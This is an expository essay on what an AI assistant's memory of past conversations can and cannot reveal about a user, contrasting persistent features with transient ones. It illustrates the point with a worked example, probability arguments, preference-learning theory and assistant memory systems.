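# Persistent and transient user features in AI assistant personalization

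## What an assistant cannot see about its user

Personalization in AI assistants means adapting responses to the individual user. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do this mainly by storing information from earlier conversations and using it in later ones. Much of what makes a response good for a particular person never appears in the request. Past conversations can supply some of this information, such as what the person already knows, how they like to read, and what they are working on. It is less clear whether past conversations can reveal the person's current state or circumstances.

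A user called Ruth is teaching herself to use spreadsheets. Most evenings she pastes in a formula that returns an error and asks, "Why doesn't this work?" She wants a full explanation of what the function expects, what she gave it, and how to spot the mistake next time. One Thursday she asks the same question with a budget due in ten minutes. The best response is now only the corrected formula, because she doesn't have time for a page on how lookup functions treat missing values, though she would have enjoyed one on Wednesday. Her wording is the same on both evenings, and she still likes explanations and will want them again on Friday.

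### Features that last and features that pass

An *occasion* is one episode of use, such as a session or a single request, for which the assistant must choose a response. A *hidden feature* is a fact about the user that the assistant does not observe but that affects which response is best. Ruth's hurry is a hidden feature, and so was her liking for explanations until she had shown it a few times. A *persistent feature*, such as the user's values, expertise or standing tastes, stays the same or nearly the same across many occasions. A *transient feature*, such as mood, today's goal, or a shortage of time, money or sleep, is set largely afresh on each occasion.

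Designers of personalized systems make much the same distinction. *TAMEing Long Contexts in Personalization* (2025), which describes an assistant for images and text, separates long-term attributes (a pet's name, a favourite food) from short-term ones (an ongoing activity, a recent physical condition). *EpiPersona* (2026) describes a stable preference as one that carries over from one dialogue to another and is unlikely to change with short-term or situational factors. Hong, Kveton and colleagues had already described a recommender system user's unobserved state as covering both lasting preferences and shorter-term intents in *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020).

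The topic of a fact about a user doesn't determine whether the fact is persistent or transient. A health problem may be a chronic illness or a cold, and a shortage of money may come from a low income that lasts for years or an account that is empty until payday. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a user exploring a new hobby with an expert who has a consistent working style, and lists telling such cases apart among the field's open questions. These two users can look alike in conversation logs for quite a while.

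Transient features sometimes leave traces in the message. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) imagine a student, John, who writes to a professor twice, once when he has been stuck for hours and is starting to panic, and once when he has two promising ideas to talk over. A good professor gives John the same information both times but reassures him first when he is anxious. A *cue* is anything observable on the present occasion that carries information about a transient feature. John's emails are full of cues, but Ruth's four words contain none. The stakes can matter as much as mood. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the same person may need one response when casually exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision.

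### Persistence depends on the gap between occasions

Whether a feature counts as persistent depends on how far apart the occasions being compared are. Suppose Ruth spends a week on her budget. The project persists across that week's sessions, so a note from Monday is still useful on Thursday. Over a year, the budget is one project among many, and the note is out of date almost as soon as she finishes.

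OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for take-out. An assistant with a stale memory recommends restaurants in Singapore. The newer system revises its stored note as time passes, from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The revised note will always be true, but it is no longer relevant to where the user should get dinner.

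Latent state-trait theory, a branch of psychological measurement that splits a person's repeated scores into a stable level and deviations from it, gives the point an exact form. Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman (2016), in *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, describe models in which part of each deviation carries over to the next measurement:

d(t) = β · d(t − 1) + ζ(t)

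Here d(t) is the person's deviation from their own stable level at time t, β is the share that carries over, and ζ(t) is whatever is new. They note that deviations of mood typically last at least a few hours, and that carry-over becomes less likely as the gap between measurements grows. If β were 0.8 per hour (a figure chosen only for illustration), about half of a bad mood would remain after three hours and less than one per cent after a day. So if Ruth writes twice in one afternoon, her first message is decent evidence of her state when she writes the second, but a message from Thursday is nearly worthless for judging her state on Monday.

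### Drift, context and error

Ruth's reactions can also vary for reasons unrelated to transient features, and the different causes are easy to confuse in a record of her behaviour.

*Drift* is slow change in a feature that otherwise persists. By spring Ruth is good at spreadsheets and wants shorter explanations every evening, whether or not she has a deadline. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on timestamped records of real users' activity, describes preferences that strengthen, fade, become more specific or reverse. Drift can mislead an assistant that relies on old evidence, but the user's recent history usually corrects the error.

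Another is a *contextual preference*, a lasting preference that applies only in certain circumstances. Perhaps Ruth always wants bare answers at work and explanations at home. Her preference is stable, but it has two parts. Psychologists can detect this by recording the situation each answer refers to. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, use data from a study in which 425 people filled in a personality questionnaire on two dates about eleven days apart, each time once for their offline life and once for their online life. Because the setting is recorded, a latent state–trait model can estimate a separate stable level for each setting and count only what fails to repeat within a setting as a deviation. Without that record, differences between settings are counted as deviations, and a contextual preference looks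 like a transient feature.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, use a similar idea in a model of behaviour for simulated populations. In their model, each person has a lasting set of identities, such as employee, parent and friend, and the situation activates one of them. The set persists while the active identity changes, so a single change in behaviour can have both a persistent and a transient part.

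Random error affects Ruth's feedback without affecting which response was best for her, whereas her hurry affects both. She might tap the thumbs-down button by accident, or rate two equally good answers and happen to prefer the first. Geiser and colleagues can separate error from real changes of mood because their participants answer several questions on each occasion. A change of mood tends to shift the ratings for "calm" and "content" together, while error disturbs each one independently. An assistant can rarely make this comparison, because it may get only one reaction per evening, or none.

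This makes the unusual evening hard to interpret. *PersonaMem-v3* treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible shift in what the user wants. This rule is sensible for recovering lasting preferences, but it would dismiss what Ruth did on Thursday as noise, when in fact she meant it and her tastes had not changed.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the idea of *hidden context* to preference learning for language models. Preference learning fits a scoring model to people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hidden context is any information that affects people's choices but that the scoring model does not receive as input.

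The standard theory gives each response a single utility, u(a). Siththaranjan and colleagues instead write u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, drawn from some probability distribution. A scoring model that never receives z can return only one number per response, so it has to average over z in some way.

One example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer ones a great deal.

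The kind of averaging depends on the data. If people reported their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would converge on the expected utility, the plain average of u(a, z) over z. Preference learning uses only comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting-theory measure of the average probability that a response beats an alternative. A Borda count reflects how a response ranks against the others in each context but ignores the size of the gaps in utility, which is why the Pell Grant is left out.

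The same thing can happen within one person. Suppose Ruth is in a hurry one evening in five, and give her two possible answers some invented utilities:

| | Unhurried (4 evenings in 5) | Hurried (1 evening in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Corrected formula only | 8 | 9 | 8.2 |

Regression on these utilities favours the bare formula, which averages 8.2, over the full explanation, which averages 8.0. Preference learning favours the full explanation, because Ruth picks it in four out of five direct comparisons. Either policy gives her the worse answer on some evenings. An assistant that could tell which answer suited each evening would average 9.8.

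Better statistics help only up to a point. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by expected utility, however many comparisons it has. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on artificial data in which a hidden coin flip affected only the top fifth of the responses, and it correctly produced wide ranges for those responses. A wide range is a sign that something unseen affects a response's utility, but it doesn't reveal the missing fact, such as whether Ruth is in a hurry tonight.

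Their examples of z include lasting facts (income, the identity of the person giving feedback), passing ones (the day of the week) and pure noise. When a developer pools anonymous data from many people, the difference between these hardly matters, because the scoring model misses all of them equally. It matters a great deal for an assistant with a long record of one user. We can split z into a persistent part θ and a part s(t) that belongs to the occasion t, which makes the utility u(a, θ, s(t)). Every evening with Ruth is further evidence about the same θ. But if s(t) starts afresh each time, past evenings can establish that she is in a hurry one evening in five without establishing whether she is in a hurry tonight. *Single-shot ambiguity* is the uncertainty about the present occasion that remains after an assistant has made the best possible use of history and the current request.

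### How an assistant carries history forward

*History* means everything the assistant has observed of this user on earlier occasions. *Memory* is the part of that history that a system stores and can bring into later use. An assistant's language model keeps nothing from one use to the next; Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) call such models natively stateless in *AI Meets Brain*. Continuity usually comes from software around the model that extracts, updates, retrieves and uses records in a cycle.

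While Ruth chats, or afterwards, the software might extract a short note that she is learning spreadsheets and likes to know why a formula fails. It saves the note outside the model, either merging it with older notes or replacing them. When Ruth makes her next request, the software searches for notes that resemble it, sometimes weighing other factors. It then places the chosen notes next to the request in the model's context window (the text the model processes at one time), and the model generates a response from both. Developers can also train facts about a user into the model, but *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) explains that updating these facts is difficult and often requires retraining.

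Commercial assistants differ in how they remember users. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong signals such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and the 2026 system builds on it. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant doesn't keep every detail and looks for past context only when this is likely to improve a response. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude saves notes by topic during a chat and can search earlier conversations. Its examples of what Claude remembers include the user's role, projects, communication preferences and working style, nearly all of which last for at least weeks.

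Such a store records lasting features of the user far more often than passing ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from volunteers' ChatGPT accounts and found that users had not explicitly requested 96% of them. Roughly half the entries contained psychological information. Of those, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, while 14% recorded emotions. This pattern follows from OpenAI's policy of favouring lasting details over short-lived ones. The entries come from the saved-notes feature, and the proportions may differ in the newer background process.

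On the Thursday of the deadline, the search finds the note about explanations because it matches the request, and the note makes a long answer more likely. Whether memory failed here depends on what Ruth had said before. If she mentioned on Tuesday that the budget was due on Thursday evening, a better memory system would have kept that fact. But if the deadline came up an hour ago and she told nobody, even a perfect record of every earlier conversation would lack it.

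Published work on personalization contains three views of what a user's history can reveal, mostly as assumptions built into user models and rarely as explicit arguments. The first is that the features that matter are persistent, so a long enough history will reveal them. The second is that some features are set anew on each occasion, so their current values remain uncertain no matter how long the history is. The third is that transient states follow patterns, such as budgets that are always due on a Thursday, and an assistant can learn these patterns from history and use them to predict the user's current state.

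## The case that a longer history will reveal what matters

Most of what an assistant needs to know about Ruth stays the same from week to week. She is new to spreadsheets, wants to understand her mistakes, and gets lost when an answer assumes she knows the jargon. She rarely mentions any of this when she asks about a formula, so an assistant without memory can give her the same unhelpful answers every evening. The case for a longer history starts from the view that lasting facts like these account for much of the difference between a good answer and a bad one, and that users leave them unsaid but reveal a little about them in each conversation.

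A long history can reveal a user's taste even when some choices go against it. Suppose Ruth either likes explanations and picks the explained answer over the bare one 80% of the time, or dislikes them and picks it 20% of the time. Slips, odd moods and busy evenings account for the exceptions. An assistant starts with even odds and sees her pick the explained answer on four evenings out of five. Each of those four choices multiplies the odds that she likes explanations by four, and the one against divides them by four, which leaves odds of 64 to 1. As long as her taste stays fixed and the disturbances on different evenings are unrelated, enough evenings will bring the assistant as close to certainty as anyone could want.

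A longer history helps an assistant choose between explanations of a user's behaviour only if those explanations predict different behaviour. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announces a feature that lets Google's Gemini assistant draw on a user's other Google apps. It describes a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when in fact the parent loves a son who plays it. Both explanations predict the same photos, so another hundred would not help Gemini choose between them, but the parent could settle the question by saying "I don't like golf".

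### Stable tastes in economics

Economists often make the same assumption when they model repeated choices, such as a commuter's daily choice between bus and car. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, set out the usual model. On occasion t, person n gets this utility from option j:

U(n, t, j) = V(x(n, t, j), β(n, t)) + ε(n, t, j)

Here x stands for the features the analyst can observe, such as fare and journey time. The person's tastes, β, are the weights they put on those features. The last term, ε, is random and covers everything the analyst can't observe. The person picks the option with the highest utility. Under the standard assumption about how ε varies, the probability of picking option j is e raised to the power V(j), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options.

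Written this way, the model allows a person's tastes to differ on every occasion. But one choice reveals very little about a whole set of weights, so analysts need a way to combine a person's choices. The standard solution, which Revelt and Train introduced in 1998, is to fix each person's tastes:

β(n, t) = β(n) for every occasion t

The assumption is that people differ from one another, but each person applies the same weights to every choice. Krueger and colleagues connect this to the view that an individual's tastes are stable, which they credit to Stigler and Becker (1977). They also describe models in which tastes vary from one occasion to the next around a personal average. In work on film recommendations, Yehuda Koren found that old ratings stay useful for predicting new ones, which gives the assumption some support.

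The best response can change even when tastes don't. An economist who holds tastes fixed will explain a change in behaviour by a change in circumstances, such as prices or income. On this view, Ruth liked explanations as much as ever on Thursday but had less time for them. The model can account for the deadline if the analyst has included it among the features in x. If not, the deadline becomes part of ε, which the model treats as a new random draw for each choice. A thousand of Ruth's past choices would then give an excellent estimate of β but no information about tonight's ε.

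Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, applies the fixed-taste assumption to language models and derives an unusually strong guarantee from it. In Kang's model, the value to user i of response a to request x is

R(i, x, a) = λ(i) · φ(x, a)

The function φ scores a response on a limited number of dimensions shared by all users, such as length and formality, and λ(i) lists how much user i cares about each one. Kang measures a learner's *regret*, the total value lost over all interactions when its top-ranked response is not the user's best one. If the users are diverse enough, the expected regret of a simple learner that favours whatever currently looks best stays within a fixed limit, however long it runs.

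"Diverse enough" means that the users' tastes together cover every dimension that could change which response is best. A user's choices reveal little about dimensions that user doesn't care about, so the learner must find out about those from other users. If the users aren't diverse enough, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class. The theorem also requires a finite set of users and a minimum gap between each user's best response and the next best. Kang notes that some studies find that personalized methods beat ordinary ones, while others find that they do no better or even worse. The theorem can't cover Ruth's deadline unless she mentions it, because λ(i) is the same every evening and only the request x can vary.

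### What linked judgements reveal

Developers often pool people's comparisons of responses without using any record of who made each one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can lose information that no amount of anonymous data will restore.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, nine users in ten slightly prefer response B to response A, valuing B at 1 and A at 0.5. The tenth user finds B offensive and values it at −10, against 0.5 for A. On average, B is worse by 0.6. Shirali and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing B rises smoothly with its advantage in utility and is one half when there is no advantage. Under this model, B wins 56% of comparisons. If everyone in a second population preferred B by 0.24, B would also win 56% of comparisons, but there it would be the better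 response on average.

| | One in ten offended | Everyone mildly in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of B in utility | −0.60 | +0.24 |
| Chance that a random user picks B | 56% | 56% |
| Chance that the same user picks B twice | 35% | 31% |

Anonymous data can't distinguish the two populations, although the right ranking is different in each. In general, no method can reliably learn to rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two responses and two types of user (Proposition 5.1). Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an earlier version for users who always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with utility.

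One of their proofs takes any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by 100, and adds people who are indifferent between all the responses until the original users make up one person in a hundred. The average utilities stay the same, because 100 times one hundredth is one. But 99% of the comparisons are now coin flips, and the original users can't express their much stronger preferences, because each of them still makes only one choice per comparison. With a larger multiplier, the data can be made as close to random as we like, whichever response has the higher average utility. A method that worked for every population would have to find the right ranking from this nearly random data, and it can't do better than chance.

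Having the same person judge twice avoids the problem. As the last row of the table shows, the two populations then produce different results, because the offended users reject B both times. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements from the same person to estimate how much users disagree, and correct the training method accordingly. This brings the result closer to the true average, but not exactly to it. They also suggest that developers with enough data on each type of user train a separate scoring model for each type and average the scores.

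The practical loss from anonymity may be moderate. In a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, a scoring model trained on anonymous data agreed with the true average ranking in 89.6% of cases. Agreement rose to 93.9% when all three types judged every pair.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call what is missing *persistent annotator identity*, meaning that hidden context lasts beyond a single judgement. One of their examples is a person's dominant hand, which affects all of that person's judgements and may determine the side on which they want a robot to hand them things.

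Suppose half the users value items A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the other half value C at 1 and A and B at 0. (The numbers are invented, but the comparison follows theirs.) Without this link, a method that estimates the spread of opinion separately for each item can't distinguish the three, because half the users like each one. But giving everyone A and then B leaves half the users with nothing they like, while B and then C gives every user one item they like. A method can detect this difference only if it keeps each group's values together.

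Their own method searches for complete sets of values that could each belong to one group. It starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded preferences in a random order, discarding candidates that get a preference wrong. It skips any preference that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Different orders favour different groups, so repeating the process many times produces a varied collection. The method then makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again. It has no labels for who gave which judgement, whereas an assistant with a user's history has that information from the start.

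Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that ignoring this link is "not an issue" in one-off settings such as typical language-model training, where the risk of a response depends only on the spread of opinion about it. They consider the link important in tasks with a sequence of related decisions. An assistant that serves the same person for months is arguably closer to the second case.

However, linking judgements helps only if the hidden context stays with the person. Suppose instead that every user is in a mood to find response B offensive on one random evening in ten. B still wins 56% of single comparisons. If the same user judges on two different evenings, the chance of picking B both times is 56% of 56%, or 31%, just as it would be if everyone were mildly in favour. Linking the two judgements therefore doesn't reveal the offence, even though it is as strong and as common as before.

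### A test over twenty sessions

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant can learn a user's preferences over many sessions and so give better help. The language model Llama-3.3-70B played 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as keeping answers to three sentences, ending with a summary, or covering one small step at a time. Each user brought the assistant 20 problems, one per session, from each of five question sets covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine.

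Only the simulated user could see the problem, and it kept a draft answer throughout the conversation. It updated the draft when a response was helpful and satisfied all three preferences. If a response broke a preference, the user demanded a correction and left the draft unchanged, even if the response contained the right answer.

After each session, the assistant reviewed the conversation and rewrote its notes about what the user wanted and how to provide it. The software put these notes into the assistant's instructions for the next session, and at every turn it also picked out the ones most relevant to the conversation. The notes were about a hundredth of the length of the full transcripts. As a comparison, the researchers also ran an assistant that received the user's preferences in full at the start. With Llama-3.3-70B as the assistant, the averages over the five question sets were:

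| | No memory | Memory | Preferences given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 41.8% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Corrections per session | 2.98 | 1.96 | 1.61 |
| Turns per session | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.2 |

Memory therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible reduction in corrections, and the assistant with memory got as many answers right as the one that had the preferences from the start. Corrections and conversation length improved fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off over the last ten. We should expect this if the facts are fixed and the user states them plainly, since a few sessions are then enough to learn them.

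The quality of the notes mattered. Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller model, scored 36.2% without memory and 35.2% with it, but reached 39.6% after the researchers trained it to write better notes. Giving Llama-3.3-70B the full transcripts of all its earlier sessions also lowered its score on the medical questions, from 45.8% to 44.1%, while the short notes raised it to about 50%.

The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can learn lasting preferences from conversation. It can't show how much of a real user's needs those preferences cover, because the simulated users had no passing needs. Their instructions described the preferences as non-negotiable, and no user had a deadline that changed how much a three-sentence limit mattered. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real users may reveal preferences only indirectly, or have preferences that depend on context or change over time.

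They also ran a study in which 19 people from a university used assistants with and without memory for coding, writing and mathematics. By the third session, the median conversation on coding tasks took 6 turns with memory and 10 without, and on mixed tasks it took 4 turns with memory and 8 without. Participants said that the assistant with memory handled vague requests well, but that restating their preferences during the session worked better than relying on the ones it had learned.

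The participants were real people, but the researchers assigned them a fixed set of preferences to enforce, to which they could add their own. The study took each person about an hour and a half. The result therefore supports the simulation's findings about how memory works, but it doesn't test the assumption that users' needs stay the same. Testing that would require following people for weeks as they used an assistant for their own purposes.

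### What the companies say memory is for

The companies that make the leading assistants describe memory similarly. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that memory lets ChatGPT learn a user's "preferences, projects, and constraints" so that new conversations don't start from scratch. The company wants ChatGPT to carry useful context forward, follow preferences, and keep its information current. In one example, a user asks what to buy for an underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible, whereas with memory it recommends a part that fits the user's camera.

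OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives another example, in which a user once mentioned liking Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when the user asks what to have for lunch. History helps much less here than in the camera example, because the user's camera largely determines which parts will fit, while a liking for Thai food only makes some lunches more likely to appeal. The user may have eaten Thai food last night, or have only five minutes to eat.

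Google describes similar aims. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that someone who searches for "running shoes" usually wants the brands and styles they prefer, so the user's history and preferences should inform the results. Woodward describes asking Gemini about tyres for a family minivan and getting a suggestion of tyres for all-weather driving that referred to road trips in the family's photos. Anthropic's examples of what Claude remembers are also mostly lasting facts.

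OpenAI and Google have both told users that personalization improves with use. Search Engine Journal quotes OpenAI: "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." In *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, Google promises more personalized responses "the more you use it". Both statements could be true even if improvement levels off after a few weeks, as it did over the later sessions of Mehri and colleagues' simulation.

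Neither company claims that history reveals everything. Venkatachary warns that Gemini may miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. Users have run into the second kind of mistake. A Mint columnist who asked Gemini about cold feet was advised to soak them in Darjeeling tea, a favourite drink. A longer history might eventually correct the mistake about the divorce, but it would probably not prevent the coffee-shop itinerary, because the user does like coffee.

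### What the view has to assume

A long history is enough only if whatever it leaves out either matters little or shows up in the request. We can use the utilities invented earlier for Ruth to quantify "little". A full explanation was worth 10 to her on an unhurried evening. On a hurried one it was worth 0, while the bare formula was worth 9.

If Ruth is in a hurry one evening in fifty, an assistant that always explains scores an average of 9.8. An assistant that could also tell which evenings were hurried would score 9.98. It would be reasonable to ignore a difference of 0.18. But with one hurried evening in five, as in the earlier example, even the best fixed policy loses 1.6 per evening, and this loss continues after the assistant has learned all of Ruth's persistent features.

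The assistant can avoid that loss if Ruth's request shows that she is in a hurry. If she had written "Why doesn't this work? Budget due in ten minutes", the assistant could have combined the deadline with what it knew of her tastes and sent only the formula. In the economists' notation, the deadline would have moved from ε to x. But her actual message contained the same four words as on any other evening, so the case for history holds only if such messages are rare or little depends on them.

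## The case that history cannot reveal the present occasion

On the second view of what history can reveal, an assistant with ten years of records would be almost as unsure whether Ruth is in a hurry tonight as one with ten weeks of records. This follows from a short probability argument.

### A loss that more history cannot remove

As before, θ stands for Ruth's persistent features and s for tonight's transient ones. Let x be tonight's request and H the history. We can take θ to include lasting habits, such as how often she is in a hurry and how she tends to write when she is. The argument assumes that

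P(s, x | θ, H) = P(s, x | θ)

This means that someone who already knew everything lasting about Ruth would learn nothing more about tonight's state or tonight's request by reading the record of earlier evenings. Summing both sides over all possible values of s gives P(x | θ, H) = P(x | θ). Dividing the first equation by this one gives

P(s | θ, x, H) = P(s | θ, x)

History no longer appears on the right-hand side. It can help an assistant only by helping it estimate θ, which affects what the assistant should expect tonight.

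The next step is to put a price on the doubt that remains. Let L(a, θ, s) be the loss from giving response a to a user with features θ and s. Our assistant chooses a after seeing x and H. Compare it with a better-informed assistant that also knows θ exactly. The better-informed one could always copy the other's choice, so at its best it can't do worse on average. For each request it picks the response with the lowest average loss over the states that are still possible. Its expected loss is therefore

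E[ min over a of E( L(a, θ, s) | θ, x ) ]

The inner expectation averages over tonight's possible states, and the outer one averages over users and requests. No assistant that works from x and H alone can have a lower expected loss than the formula's value, however long H is. This value is the expected loss from single-shot ambiguity.

That loss is zero if the same response is best in every state that could have led to the request. Suppose a good mood makes Ruth rate every answer one point higher. The assistant can't see her mood, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, simulate a choice between two options whose rewards fluctuate constantly, mostly because of a disturbance that affects both equally. Over 1,000 rounds of one run, the better option changed only five times. The learners' losses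 depended on how fast the difference between the two rewards changed and hardly at all on the shared fluctuations.

The loss from not knowing the user's present state also depends on which responses are available. In the earlier example with one hurried evening in five, the better of Ruth's two answers averaged 8.2, while an assistant that knew her state would have averaged 9.8. Suppose a third answer, with the corrected formula at the top and the explanation underneath, is worth 9 to her on an unhurried evening and 8 on a hurried one. It averages 8.8, which cuts the loss from 1.6 to 1.0. For many everyday questions, a well-organised answer like this may make the user's hurry almost irrelevant. Compromise is harder when the assistant acts for the user, since it can't both send an email tonight and hold it until morning.

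### Where the error stops shrinking

Suppose the level of detail Ruth wants on evening t is θ + s(t), where θ is her usual level and s(t) is that evening's departure from it. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and departures on different evenings are independent. After each evening, the assistant learns exactly what level she wanted.

Before the first evening, the assistant can only guess zero, and its squared error averages 2. Half of that comes from not knowing θ and half from not knowing s. After n evenings, its best estimate of θ is the sum of the levels it has seen divided by n + 1. (Dividing by n + 1 instead of n pulls the estimate towards the average user, which helps when there are few evenings to go on.) The variance that remains in θ is 1/(1 + n), so the average squared error in predicting the next evening is

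1 + 1/(1 + n)

| Evenings observed | Error from θ | Error from tonight's s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The first nine evenings remove 90% of the error that history can remove, and the next ninety remove another 9%, but the total error never falls below 1. An assistant's performance would level off in this example as it did in Mehri and colleagues' simulation, where the users had no transient features. A developer therefore can't tell from a levelling curve whether the assistant has learned everything that matters about its users or only their persistent features.

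Our example optimistically assumes that the assistant sees the right level exactly. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes *IRIS*, a system that learns from signals such as a user abandoning a session. That user may have found the answer, lost interest or taken a phone call. If each observation in our example carried an extra error with variance 2, the total after nine evenings would be 1.25 instead of 1.1. Learning would be slower, but the limit would still be 1, because it depends only on the variance of s.

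The equal variances here are only an illustration, and how high that limit is in practice is an empirical question. If s had a variance of 0.1, history would reduce the error from 1.1 to nearly 0.1, and few users would notice the remaining error.

### A hurried user, with and without a cue

Now suppose Ruth is in a hurry on 30% of evenings. On those evenings she needs only the formula, and on the others she needs the explanation. Her message doesn't indicate whether she is in a hurry.

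With enough history, an assistant can estimate as precisely as needed that Ruth is hurried on 30% of evenings. Its best policy is then to explain every time, which will be wrong on those 30%. If it instead matched the rate by sending only the formula on a random 30% of evenings, it would be wrong on 42% of them. It would explain to Ruth when she was hurried on 21% of evenings, and send her only the formula when she was unhurried on another 21%.

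A cue changes this. Suppose Ruth sends a terse message with probability 0.8 when she is in a hurry and 0.2 when she isn't. Out of 100 evenings, we should expect:

| | Terse message | Longer message |
|---|---|---|
| In a hurry (30 evenings) | 24 | 6 |
| Not in a hurry (70 evenings) | 14 | 56 |

She is in a hurry on 24 of the 38 terse evenings, or 63%, so the assistant should answer a terse message with the formula alone. After a longer message, the chance that she is in a hurry is about 10%, so the assistant should explain. This rule fails on the 14 evenings when she is terse but has plenty of time and the 6 when she is hurried but writes at length, but it lowers the error rate from 30% to 20%.

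The assistant needed history to use the cue well. If Ruth were in a hurry on only 10% of evenings, a terse message would raise the chance of a hurry to just 31%, and the assistant should still explain. Another user might, like Ruth, be in a hurry on 30% of evenings but be terse on 80% of evenings whether hurried or not. This user's terseness would not be evidence of a hurry, and an assistant that applied Ruth's rule would be wrong 62% of the time. The assistant can learn from a long record how often a user is in a hurry and what that user's terseness means, but the evidence that Ruth is in a hurry tonight comes from tonight's message.

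Min and Russo describe a similar case on a news website. In data from Yahoo's front page, articles stayed in the recommendation pool for an average of 17.9 hours before new ones replaced them. A website can use old articles to estimate how widely click rates vary, which gives it a sensible first guess about a new article. But it has to show the new article to readers to find out how popular it is.

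### What a learner can achieve when the user's state is hidden

Research on *latent bandits* generalizes the same contrast. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options and sees only the result of the option it chose. In a latent bandit, the results also depend on a hidden state, such as the type of user. As in Kang's work, the usual measure of performance is regret, here relative to the best option for the true state.

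Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, study a state that stays fixed. Their learner already knows from other users' data how well each option does on average in each state, so it only has to work out which state it is facing. It keeps a list of states that are consistent with the rewards so far. In each round it finds the state on this list that promises the highest reward and chooses the best option for that state. If the rewards then fall too far short of what the state promised, the learner strikes it off the list. Over n rounds with |S| possible states, the expected regret is at most

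3|S| + 2σ√(6|S| n log n)

where σ measures the randomness in the rewards. Dividing by n gives the average regret per round, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With five states and σ = 0.5, the values in one of their simulations, the bound on average regret is 0.64 after 500 rounds, 0.17 after 10,000 and 0.02 after a million. These are worst-case limits, in a setting where no single choice can cost more than 1.

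The guarantee weakens if the learner's prior knowledge is wrong. If its figures for the average rewards can be off by up to ε, the bound on regret grows by 2ε per round, and further rounds don't reduce this part. *Latent Order Bandits* (Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson, 2026) reduces the prior knowledge needed. The learner is given only how each type of user ranks the options, because two users may agree about which films are best while one gives five stars far more freely. The paper's regret bound grows with n in the same way, but it too assumes that each user's state is fixed.

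Now let the state take a new value in every round, with probabilities P(s) that never change, and give the learner no cue. Let μ(a, s) be the average reward of option a in state s. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, option a has an expected reward in this round of Σ P(s) μ(a, s), adding over the possible states. The learner can't expect more than the largest of these averages, whereas someone who could see the state would choose the best option for it each time. The difference per round is

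Δ = Σ P(s) · [max over a of μ(a, s)] − max over a of [Σ P(s) · μ(a, s)]

The minimum expected regret in a round, Δ, never changes, so the total expected regret over n rounds is at least nΔ. Δ is greater than zero unless a single option is best in every state that can occur. If we score a right answer to Ruth as 1 and a wrong one as 0, Δ is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

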